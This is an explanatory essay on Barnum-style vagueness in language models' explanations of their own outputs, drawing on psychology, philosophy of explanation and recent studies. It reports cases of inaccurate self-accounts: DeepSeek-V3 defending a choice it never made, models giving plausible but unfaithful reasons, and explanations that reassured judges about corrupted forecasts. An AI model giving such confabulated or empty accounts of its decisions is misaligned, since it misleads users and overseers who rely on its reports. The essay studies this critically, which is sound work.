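# Barnum-style vagueness in language models' explanations of themselves

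## Barnum statements and what models say about themselves

A Barnum statement is a description vague or common enough to fit almost anyone, which people still take as specific to themselves. Horoscopes are full of them. Psychologists have studied such statements since the 1940s, mostly as a warning about personality tests. If clients will accept nearly any description of themselves as accurate, their acceptance is no evidence that the test works. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also describe themselves. A user can ask a model why it gave an answer, or how it behaves under pressure, and it will write a fluent reply. It is much harder to tell whether the reply is specific to that answer or that model. Psychologists had the same difficulty with descriptions of people, and their tests for it also work fairly well for models.

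### One sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the standard demonstration, in which 39 students in an introductory psychology class filled out a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret hopes and were promised a short personality sketch in return. A week later each student received a typed sketch with his or her name on it, but the text of all 39 was identical. Each had thirteen sentences, most from a newsstand astrology book, including "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", "Security is one of your major goals in life" and "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you".

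The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, and only five rated it lower, for a mean of 4.26. On average they marked 10.2 of the thirteen sentences as true of themselves. Forer then read the first sentence aloud and asked who had found something similar on their own sheet. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

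The students accepted some sentences more readily than others. All but one agreed that they tended to be self-critical, but only twelve agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. The students also rated the questionnaire, and their ratings bore no significant relation to how many sentences they had accepted. One student accepted five of the thirteen sentences and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer thought it a great danger that people who accept a description go on to trust the instrument, theory or person that produced it.

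Forer called checking a description by asking its subject "personal validation", and he objected to it on logical grounds. Having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. Similarly, almost every psychological trait is present in everyone to some degree, and people differ in how strong the trait is and how much it matters relative to their other traits. A description that mentions a trait without saying how strong it is will therefore be true of almost everyone.

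The name "Barnum effect" came seven years later. Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, took it from a colleague, Donald Paterson, who used to speak of "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the circus owner. Meehl applied it to clinical procedures that seem to succeed only because their descriptions of the patient are trivially true. His definition also includes the way trivial statements make the others easier to accept. If a report contains nine safe sentences and one risky, mistaken one, a reader who finds the nine accurate may well accept the tenth too.

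Meehl also supplied some arithmetic. Let P be the share of a population that has some trait and Q the share that lacks it. Let p₁ be the share of people with the trait whom a test flags, and p₂ the share of people without it whom the test flags by mistake. A positive result is then more likely to be right than wrong only if

P / Q > p₂ / p₁

If a test flags 80% of brain-damaged patients and 15% of other patients, and one patient in ten at the clinic has brain damage, most of its positive results are wrong even though the test is valid. The ratio of patients with brain damage to those without it (P/Q) is about 0.11, which is lower than the ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate (p₂/p₁), about 0.19. Barnum statements, by contrast, describe traits that nearly everyone in the clinic has, so a psychologist can assert them without a test and nearly always be right. Meehl's example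 is the report that a known psychiatric patient "may have problems with his sexuality". A high rate of correct statements therefore means little unless we know how accurate a description would be if its author knew nothing about the person.

Meehl had figures for that comparison from a thesis by Charles Halbower. Halbower used fixed rules to turn patients' answers on a long personality questionnaire into descriptions, and correlated each one with a description by the patient's own therapist. For four outpatients, the correlations ranged from .68 to .88. Clinicians had also described "the average patient", and for three of the four outpatients this generic description correlated only .09, .31 and .32 with the therapist's. For the fourth, whose answers fit the clinic's most common pattern, it reached .74, which was better than clinicians managed when they interpreted the questionnaire results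 in the usual way. The exact numbers deserve little weight because there were only four patients. The design is more valuable, because it scores the generic description as well, so readers can check whether the specific one does better.

### Why "is this accurate?" is the wrong question

By the 1980s there were dozens of variations on the classroom experiment. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed them and repeated an older classification of the statements that people accept as describing themselves. Some are vague ("you enjoy a certain amount of change and variety in life"). Some are double-headed, covering both possibilities, as in saying that the client is cheerful and optimistic but gets depressed at times. Others describe what is typical of the client's group, as when a psychologist tells a student that study is not always easy. Many are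 flattering, and nearly every experiment that varied how flattering the sketches were found that people accept favourable ones more readily than unfavourable ones.

People accept many of these statements because the statements fit them and because they have nothing to compare the statements with. The subtitle of the 1949 paper attributes all of this to gullibility, but Dickson and Kelly disagree, and they seem to be right. A student who agrees that they are self-critical has made no mistake. Asking people whether such a statement is accurate therefore doesn't reveal what is wrong with it, since they can honestly say yes.

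Accuracy ratings can even favor vague feedback over real results. In one experiment in the review, Harris and Greene gave students feedback from a real personality test, Barnum feedback, and feedback that reversed their real scores. The students rated the Barnum version as more accurate than the real one. They also rated it as less individual, so they could see the problem when asked. In an earlier study by Greene, students similarly called a general sketch accurate but denied that it described them as unique people. Dickson and Kelly doubt that people draw this distinction without prompting, because people so often treat a good accuracy rating as proof that the test works.

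### Picking one's own profile out of several

Psychologists address this problem by giving each person several unnamed profiles, including their own, and testing whether people pick their own more often than they would by chance. A statement that fits everyone doesn't help them choose, because it fits them equally well in any profile. Forer's 39 students all received the same sketch, so they could only have guessed in this test.

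*Science versus the stars* (2008) shows that asking people to rate the accuracy of personality descriptions and asking them to pick out their own can give different results. It gave 52 college students one real and one bogus astrological summary of their personality, and one real and one bogus summary from a standard personality questionnaire. The students picked out their real questionnaire profile more often than chance, but not their real horoscope. The Barnum effect appeared in the accuracy ratings of both, so the ratings alone would have given little reason to prefer the questionnaire.

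A failed match counts against a description only if the judge could have recognised a good one. Carlson (1983) ran into this problem in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, which asked volunteers to pick their own horoscope from three. The 83 people in the test group succeeded 34% of the time, about what guessing would give. But the volunteers also tried to pick out their own results from an established personality test, and they did no better than a control group whose members chose among three profiles of other people (45% against 42%). They may have been unable to read the graphs, or people may be poor at recognising true descriptions of themselves, so Carlson drew no conclusion from the volunteers' half of the experiment. A careful matching study therefore includes a description already known to be informative.

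### Reasons that anyone could have given

A personality sketch is someone else's description of a person. When a user asks a language model for its reasons, the answer is more like a person's explanation of their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such explanations often come from common theories about behaviour and owe little to introspection about how the person decided.

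In their best-known study, passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. They said they chose it because Tide is the best-known brand, or because their mother used it.

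Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, and report the answer. Someone who says "I liked the people at the party" may have consulted a general idea of why people enjoy parties, then checked that no enemies were there. That reason would suit almost any guest at almost any party but, unlike a line in a horoscope, it can easily be false. For example, position influenced which stockings the shoppers chose, regardless of what they believed.

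The strongest evidence for this view comes from comparing people's reports about themselves with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected their judgments of the applicant. Other women, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect them. The two sets of answers were nearly the same, with correlations from .77 to .99. Both groups were right about judgments of intelligence, where everybody knows what is supposed to matter. The readers' reports of what affected their liking for the applicant correlated at –.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders were about as wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it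 is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation.

People can sometimes pass that test. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or between films, each with nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated strongly with the weights the researchers estimated from the choices, averaging .80 and .86 in two studies with homes and .57 with films. Observers who had seen all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy did clearly worse than the participant. These results conflict less with Nisbett and Wilson's than they seem to, because people expect to weigh things like size and location when they choose a home, while Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked their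 situations largely because they expected people to go wrong. Philosophers also dispute the older evidence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is directed at. The general claim that people don't know their own reasons now looks too strong. The rule about outsiders still holds, and Morris and colleagues rely on a version of it.

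### Three kinds of text from a model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, and the model recommends rejecting one. The model might produce three sorts of text about itself.

- **A chain of thought** is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. For example: "Repayments would take 60% of her income and the limit is 40%, so decline."
- **An explanation after the answer** is a reply to somebody who asks why. For example: "I considered the applicant's overall financial profile and found the risk too high."
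- **A self-report** is a statement about the model's general tendencies or current state. For example: "I rarely change a recommendation just because an applicant objects."

The term self-explanation covers any account of why a model gave one particular output, whether the model wrote it before the answer or after.

The timing matters because a model writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, though it may not. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it and can only describe, accurately or not, what happened. A self-report is a claim about many cases, so checking it requires running the model on many cases.

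An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces a reader, and *faithful* to the extent that it matches what actually produced the output. A shopper who says they chose the stockings for their weave gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The bank model's remark about overall risk is also plausible, and it is hard to call unfaithful, but it would fit almost any refusal. Asking loan officers whether it sounds right would repeat the mistake of personal validation, and the officers would be worse placed to judge than Forer's students because the description isn't about them.

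A *simulator* is a person or another model that tries to predict a model's output, with or without its explanation. Comparing the two sets of predictions shows how much the explanation helped. The predictions made without it serve as a baseline, like Halbower's average patient, which showed how accurate a description could be using only generalities. If the chain of thought above is faithful, a simulator that sees it can work out that the same applicant would probably get the loan if repayments took 30% of her income. A simulator that sees only the remark about overall risk has to rely on what banks usually do.

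## What makes an explanation vague

Suppose a bank's model declines a loan application and someone asks why. One possible explanation is that the model "weighed all relevant factors". Another is that the applicant's debt exceeded 40% of her income. Only the second changes what a reader expects the model to do with the next applicant.

An explanation is vague to the extent that it fails to rule out outputs the reader would otherwise think possible. It is empty if the reader would predict the same outputs without it. The reader has to predict outputs for other inputs, usually changed versions of the original one (counterfactuals), because the reader already knows the original output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) makes this point against earlier tests, which asked people to predict a model's output on the same input the explanation was about, even though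 the explanation might contain that output.

On this definition, vagueness depends partly on the reader. "Banks prefer applicants with less debt" may be news to a teenager but not to a loan officer. Anyone who measures vagueness has to specify who the reader is and what that reader already knew.

Philosophers usually call a term vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. "Her debt was too high" is vague in that sense because it gives no cut-off, but it still rules out a lot, since a reader will expect the model to approve a similar applicant with no debt. The entry also mentions an everyday sense of "vague", abnormally general, which is closer to the one used here.

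### Any answer, any input, any model

An explanation can be generic in three ways, and each has its own test.

An explanation may be vague because it fits **any answer**. "Weighed all relevant factors" would suit an approval as well as a refusal. One test is to hide the decision and ask readers which decision the explanation belongs to. Another is to tell the model that it gave the opposite answer and see whether it defends that one instead. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with the model DeepSeek-V3. In one case the model had compared two chatbot responses, chosen B, and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the experimenter thanked it for choosing A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and complained of a confusing tangent in B. The case is unusual, because the model's preference had been weak and it detected 99 of the 100 swaps in that pilot. Neither explanation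 was vague when read alone, but the model could produce a definite defence of either choice, so the test needs to cover the model as well as the text.

An explanation may also fit **any input** that received the same answer. "Her application did not meet our requirements" rules out an approval but would fit every refused applicant. A researcher can test for this by mixing up several refused applications and asking readers to match each one to its explanation, much as psychologists ask people to pick out their own profile. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) gives examples from industrial monitoring, where conventional software diagnosed why a sensor reading was abnormal and language models only put the diagnosis into words. One small model wrote, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which would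 fit every incident with that diagnosis. A larger model instead reported how far the vessel's temperature had moved from its baseline.

An explanation can use technical terms and sound expert but still be vague. For a single abrupt jump in a reading, the larger model once listed bias, drift, noise growth, a stuck value and saturation, which were all the ways the instrument could fail. This list would not help an operator who already knew the instrument had failed work out how it had failed.

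A researcher can also replace the explanation with a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but gives no usable reason. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people doing puzzles were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones, but the useful ones led to higher scores. Scores are therefore a better test than satisfaction, although the difference in scores between useful explanations and no explanation fell just short of statistical significance.

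Finally, an explanation may fit **any model**. Almost any AI assistant might say "I rarely abandon a correct answer just because a user objects" about itself. The test is whether the explanation would fit just as well if another model gave it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed models the exact questions from various behavioural tests and asked them to predict their own behaviour. The predictions correlated at only .24 with what the models did. The correlation was .28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", so asking the models about themselves did not improve their predictions.

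All three tests remove the particular answer, case or model that the explanation is meant to be about, and check how much changes. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used the same kind of control inside models. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In one model, a pattern of internal activity encoded which option the sentence named, and altering the pattern shifted the model's word probabilities as it explained its answer. A pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of this effect, so most of it didn't depend on which option the expert had named and isn't evidence that the explanation drew on the expert's supposed opinion.

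### What a specific claim costs when it is wrong

Specific explanations are riskier than vague ones. Suppose the applicant from the loan example pays off debts until they are 20% of her income, and nothing else changes. A reader who has seen only explanation A has learned nothing about whether the model will now approve the loan, and so puts the chance at 50%. After reading explanation B, the reader puts it at 90%.

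A standard way to grade such estimates is the log score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability the reader gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| | Model approves | Model declines again |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of A (50% for approval) | –1.00 | –1.00 |
| Reader of B (90% for approval) | –0.15 | –3.32 |
| B's advantage, in bits | +0.85 | –2.32 |

If claims like B hold with probability p, B does better on average only if

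0.85 × p > 2.32 × (1 – p)

which means that p must exceed about 73%. Below that, readers would be better off with the empty explanation.

The loss is so large because the reader was 90% confident in B. A reader who knew that such explanations hold only 73% of the time, and was 73% confident instead, would still gain about 0.16 bits on average over the reader of A. Explanations that are often wrong can therefore be useful if readers know how often they are wrong.

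Many graders instead look for false statements and mark the explanation down for each one. Explanation A then gets full marks every time, and B loses marks whenever it is wrong, even if it is right 95% of the time. If training or selection keeps the explanations with the fewest errors, the explainer will drift towards vague ones like A, even without any intention to deceive. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) described a deliberate version of this in *Science*, writing that soothsayers typically keep their prophecies so vague that almost nothing could prove them wrong.

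In Klymenko's experiment, explanations could pass an error check while saying little. Six automatic rules required, among other things, that each explanation name the right cause, contain no number absent from the evidence, and recommend a suitable next step. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because of a missing bracket. Yet the two smallest models quoted a measurement in only 14 to 15% of their explanations, and an explanation without numbers can't break the rule about numbers. When Klymenko read ten accepted explanations from the smallest model, none made an unsupported claim, but eight merely restated what the verdict meant.

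This is not evidence of drift, because the rules were in the prompt and nobody trained the models on them. There was also no comparison without the rules, so the small models might have been just as bland without them. Under the same rules, the largest model quoted a measurement in 65% of its explanations, so a model can pass such checks and still give specific explanations.

Lending law in the United States forbids empty reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for turning an applicant down. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, under which citing the lender's "internal standards or policies" is insufficient, and Explanation A would hardly do better. The rule still requires little detail, because a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it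 was too short. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list this requirement among the July 2026 changes to the regulation.

### False, incomplete and general explanations

It is easy to mistake a general or false explanation for a vague one. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The explanation is very general, so it rules out a lot. A reader will expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins, ostriches and every other bird. If it answers "no" for penguins, the explanation was false but not vague.

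"False" can also mean either false about the world or false about the model. The claim that all birds can fly is false about birds, but it would accurately describe a model that answers as if penguins can fly. GPT-4 gave Chen and colleagues an explanation with the opposite problem. The explanation was that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, which is reasonable as a statement about Morocco. But when they asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered no, so its explanation misled readers about the model despite being specific and plausible.

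Explanation B is incomplete because it leaves out the applicant's savings, job and credit history, but Explanation A covers all of these and is useless. Philosophers of science disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) recounts. Carl Craver thinks a famous model of how nerve cells fire is deficient because it doesn't specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes channels in the cell membrane. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens would drop everything that made no difference to whether the event occurred, so an explanation of why a window broke needn't mention what determined the shape of the pieces.

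For explanations of language models, the critics of detail seem to have the better case. A complete list of a model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful, as Chen and colleagues point out, but people could predict almost nothing from it. An omission does harm when it leads to wrong predictions. For example, if the bank's model also declines everyone who has recently changed jobs, a reader of B will be wrong about applicants with low debt and a new job.

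An explanation that is true of every model can still be informative about each one. Having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another, as Forer noted, but someone who had never seen a horse would learn something from hearing that it has two. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behaviour of other models correlated at .53 with a given model's behaviour, and at .83 on a test of which subjects it would find hard. A statement like "models find this subject hard" can therefore improve predictions about any one model, but it isn't evidence that the model knows anything about itself in particular.

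### "It fits any outcome, so it explains nothing"

People often dismiss a vague explanation with this remark. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. To explain an outcome is to show why it happened rather than something else.
2. Showing this requires information about what the outcome depends on, that is, which changes in the conditions would have led to a different outcome.
3. A statement that fits every outcome under all conditions gives no such information.

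It follows that such a statement explains nothing.

The third premise owes most to Popper, who in 1919 described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler readily explained it by feelings of inferiority, though he had never seen the child. Popper later compared two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory can explain both men's actions by feelings of inferiority, which made the first need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, so photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

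Adler's two explanations resemble DeepSeek-V3's two defences. Each is definite enough by itself, but an equally definite one was available for the opposite behaviour.

Popper wanted to know what makes a theory scientific, however, and a claim can rule out many outcomes without explaining anything. In Wesley Salmon's well-known example, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The claim "Men who take these pills don't get pregnant" rules out pregnancy for every man who takes them, but the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

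Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, supplies what is missing, and with it the second premise. An explanation, on this view, answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here E is the strength of the field, λ the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire, and ε₀ a constant. The formula gives the field's strength in the actual case and what it would be with twice the charge or at half the distance. The physics behind it also lets us work out the field of a wire bent into a circle, and shows what doesn't matter, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

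Woodward adds that the changes must be interventions, which alter one condition and affect the outcome only through it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants with heavy debts, and these people tend to apply late at night. The explanation "She applied at 2 a.m." would help a reader predict which real applicants the model rejects, but the model would still have rejected her if she had applied at noon. A fair test of an explanation therefore changes one detail of the input and keeps everything else the same.

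Not every philosopher accepts the second premise. Strevens defines relevance by what is needed to entail the outcome, not by what would have happened otherwise. Explanation A also fails by his definition, because "the model weighed all relevant factors" doesn't entail that it declined the loan. The argument against empty explanations therefore doesn't depend on Woodward being right about explanation in general.

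Its conclusion is a little too strong, though, because few statements fit every outcome under all conditions. Even explanation A, if true, rules out that the model tossed a coin or ignored the application. The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward give examples of shallow statements that still count as explanations, such as that the salt dissolved because it was placed in water. It would be more accurate to say that a nearly empty explanation explains very little, and researchers can measure how little.

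### Objections to judging explanations by prediction

People use explanations to justify decisions, teach and persuade, as well as to make predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical model might set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor could learn a lot about the patient from this without learning anything about the model, a benefit that the definition of vagueness used here doesn't capture. But the doctor should check such an argument against the patient's records. If people rely on the text as an account of the model, it has to be accurate about the model, and Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

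Explanation A also serves most of these other purposes badly. The applicant can't contest it or learn from it what to change before she applies again. It might persuade her to accept the decision, but an explanation that persuades without informing is something to guard against.

A harder objection is that some decisions have no short cause. A model might decline a loan because of thousands of small influences, none important alone. Any single reason would be false, so demanding specific explanations could lead models to invent one. That risk is real, but a short, honest explanation can still be specific. For example, the model could say, "No single factor decided this, and changing any one factor would not have changed the decision." A reader would then expect the model to refuse again if only the applicant's debt fell to 20% of her income, which a reader of A could not predict.

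Chance can also be the accurate explanation for a model's choice. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The instruction alone created no hidden choice, and the models' later answers were spread across the ten. When the researchers picked an option by random sampling and put it in the conversation history, the models' explanations followed that pick. "I had no particular reason and might choose differently next time" would have been more accurate. That explanation can also be tested by running the model again to see whether the choice changes.

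The last objection is that prediction isn't understanding. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, raises it against language models that explain people's choices. A model might correctly predict which gambles someone will accept and add that the person dislikes losses. The same choices might also fit a general dislike of risk, or a tendency to notice the most striking outcome. Mentioning all three explanations doesn't help, because the account could then be counted as correct whichever one turned out to be right.

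Wang suggests finding gambles on which the rival accounts predict different choices, or changing what counts as a loss. These are still prediction tests, with cases chosen to separate the accounts, so much of the objection is to easy test cases. Part of it still holds, because good predictions aren't enough to establish understanding. A reader might predict a model perfectly from a memorised rule without knowing how the model works, just as a clinical trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how. But if an explanation doesn't improve a reader's predictions for any change to the input, it is hard to see what the reader has learned from it about the model's behaviour.

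## Why readers accept explanations that say little

Readers rarely test an explanation by predicting what the model would do with a changed input. They usually see one explanation of one decision, and an explanation that would fit every decision of that kind also fits this one, so nothing in it looks wrong. Researchers test how much the content matters to readers by giving some people a placebo explanation and others a real one, then comparing their reactions.

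### The photocopier study

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment with empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the photocopier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier.

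If people listen to the content, an empty reason should work no better than none, but if they agree out of habit to any request that comes with a reason, it should work as well as a real one. For small favours, where the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. For large favours, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people attend to the reason only once the favour requires some effort from them.

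The evidence is much weaker than the study's fame suggests. The groups asked for a small favour had only 15 or 16 people each, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, estimates the gap at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The theory also depends on the empty reason working better for small favours than for large ones, and that difference has a standard error of 19 points. One of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis.

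Later studies give the 1978 result little support. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, found that people at copying machines complied less when a stranger said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they had listened to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. Their wording and conditions differed from the original, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, texted 280 teenagers daily reminders to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason such as "because your participation is precious" made no reliable difference to how long they wore it.

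Popular accounts often leave out the results for large favours and report that any reason will do, which the original data contradict. The effect may still be real for small favours, but it is weak evidence for claims about AI. The empty reason is more useful as a control, because a researcher who compares a good explanation only with no explanation can't tell whether people responded to its content or just to being given an explanation.

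### Satisfied without learning anything

People can let a stranger go first without thinking the stranger's reason is a good one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked participants more directly whether they found reasons good, and also tested what the participants had learned.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* gave 108 participants chess puzzles that illustrated two standard tactics, the fork and the pin. Participants first practised with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. A second got placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", which would fit any puzzle and told them nothing new. A third got useful explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved more puzzles without help.

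Each puzzle's score was 1 divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds. On the test, people given useful explanations averaged 0.129, those given placebo explanations averaged 0.102, and those given none averaged 0.110. A two-move solution scores 0.129 if it takes about 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. The averages cover 70 people, because the researchers dropped unfinished and careless attempts. The placebo group had scored highest during practice, at 0.130, so its members may have been overconfident when they started the test.

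Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though one of them received no explanations. The questionnaire may have been too crude to detect a difference.

The second study was larger and tested for equality directly. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people, 63 per group, to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. After each practice case, the placebo group read sentences like "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which would fit everyone whose best age is 70. Another placebo listed a couple's benefits, ages and lifespans, followed by the claim that these "work together to determine the best times to file", which is very close to "weighed all relevant factors". One useful explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and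 should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for people who had read no explanation. Their advantage was statistically significant only over the placebo group (p = 0.07 against no explanation), but they earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups.

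The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result only just passed the test for equality (p = 0.048). Their ratings of how much the explanations helped them understand showed neither a difference nor equality. Readers may have noticed some of what the placebos lacked, and a larger study could test this. Still, those given placebos saw up to ten in a row, so they had more chances to notice than someone who asks a chatbot about a single decision.

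People who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was –.32). But they gave these ratings after seeing during the test how well they were doing, so success may have made them think better of whatever they had read.

### Explanations written for another case

A researcher can also make a placebo by attaching a detailed explanation of one case to another case. If it works just as well there, readers aren't using the details. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included this control in a set of five experiments with 2,730 judgements.

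A conventional forecasting program predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. A standard method called SHAP estimated how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, raised or lowered a forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned these numbers into short explanations. In an earlier study, explanations made this way had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The same two models then answered questions as judges about 60 forecasts, with and without the explanations. In every comparison below, the judges also had the underlying numbers.

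| The judge's task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 0.417 | 0.392 |
| The same task, with a placebo control | 0.450 | 0.479 (placebo: 0.458) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Estimate the error after seeing five solved examples | 0.364 | 0.405 |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 0.950 | 0.983 |
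| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 0.300 | 0.150 |

In the fourth experiment, the explanations accompanied only the solved examples. None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant.

In the placebo control, each judge saw no explanation, the real one, or a placebo written for a different week. Accuracy hardly changed. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that seeing text raised judges' confidence regardless of its content.

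That conclusion is too strong. The rise with the placebo narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and both rises are small. In the first experiment, the numbers alone raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81, and the explanation added only another 0.11, which could be chance.

The accuracy figures for this task are even harder to interpret. The forecast's error was "medium" in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 0.483, better than the judges did under any condition in the first two experiments. Perhaps nobody could have done the task with the information supplied, in which case a perfect explanation of the forecast might not have helped. Carlson's astrology study had the same problem, because its volunteers couldn't recognise their own personality test results either. Accuracy with real explanations also rose from 0.392 to 0.479 between two experiments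 that gave the judges the same task and information, so a gap of two or three percentage points between real and placebo explanations means very little.

The experiment with corrupted data gives the clearest result. Lukassen and colleagues made the record of past consumption too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting program again. The language models explained the resulting forecasts as if they were sensible. The judges flagged 30% of the bad forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they saw the models' explanations.

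The explanations seem to have reassured judges whether or not the forecast was sound. By the study's estimates, they roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, for both sound and corrupted forecasts, though the increase for sound ones could be due to chance. The added trust did no harm when the forecasts were sound, so an evaluation that used only normal data would have missed the problem.

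The only judges were two language models, neither of them recent. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled even more, but they didn't test any. The models that wrote the explanations were describing a separate forecasting program and were given its numbers. The experiments are therefore evidence about how readers receive explanations, but they can't show whether a language model can correctly identify why it gave its own answers.

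### Agreeing with people or with the model

Readers also accept a model's uninformative explanations of its own answers because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what people find reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal et al., 2024) describes this training as a key source of convincing explanations and warns that people may rely on them too much.

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-explanations with human judgement and with the models' own workings. It tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on three classification tasks. The explanations largely agreed with what people thought important, but didn't fully reflect how the models reached their decisions.

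In a smaller study by the same researchers, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three models classified 200 food recalls by type of hazard and 200 film review excerpts as positive or negative. The researchers then asked the models for the phrase that had most influenced each decision. One reviewer wrote that the film hinted it might be great fun, then added, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 called the review negative and named that last sentence. Most people would choose the same sentence without knowing anything about Llama 3.

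For the reviews, the phrases the models named didn't correlate with estimates of which words had mattered, calculated from the models' internals. Those estimates are crude and often highlight punctuation, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the models named the wrong phrases.

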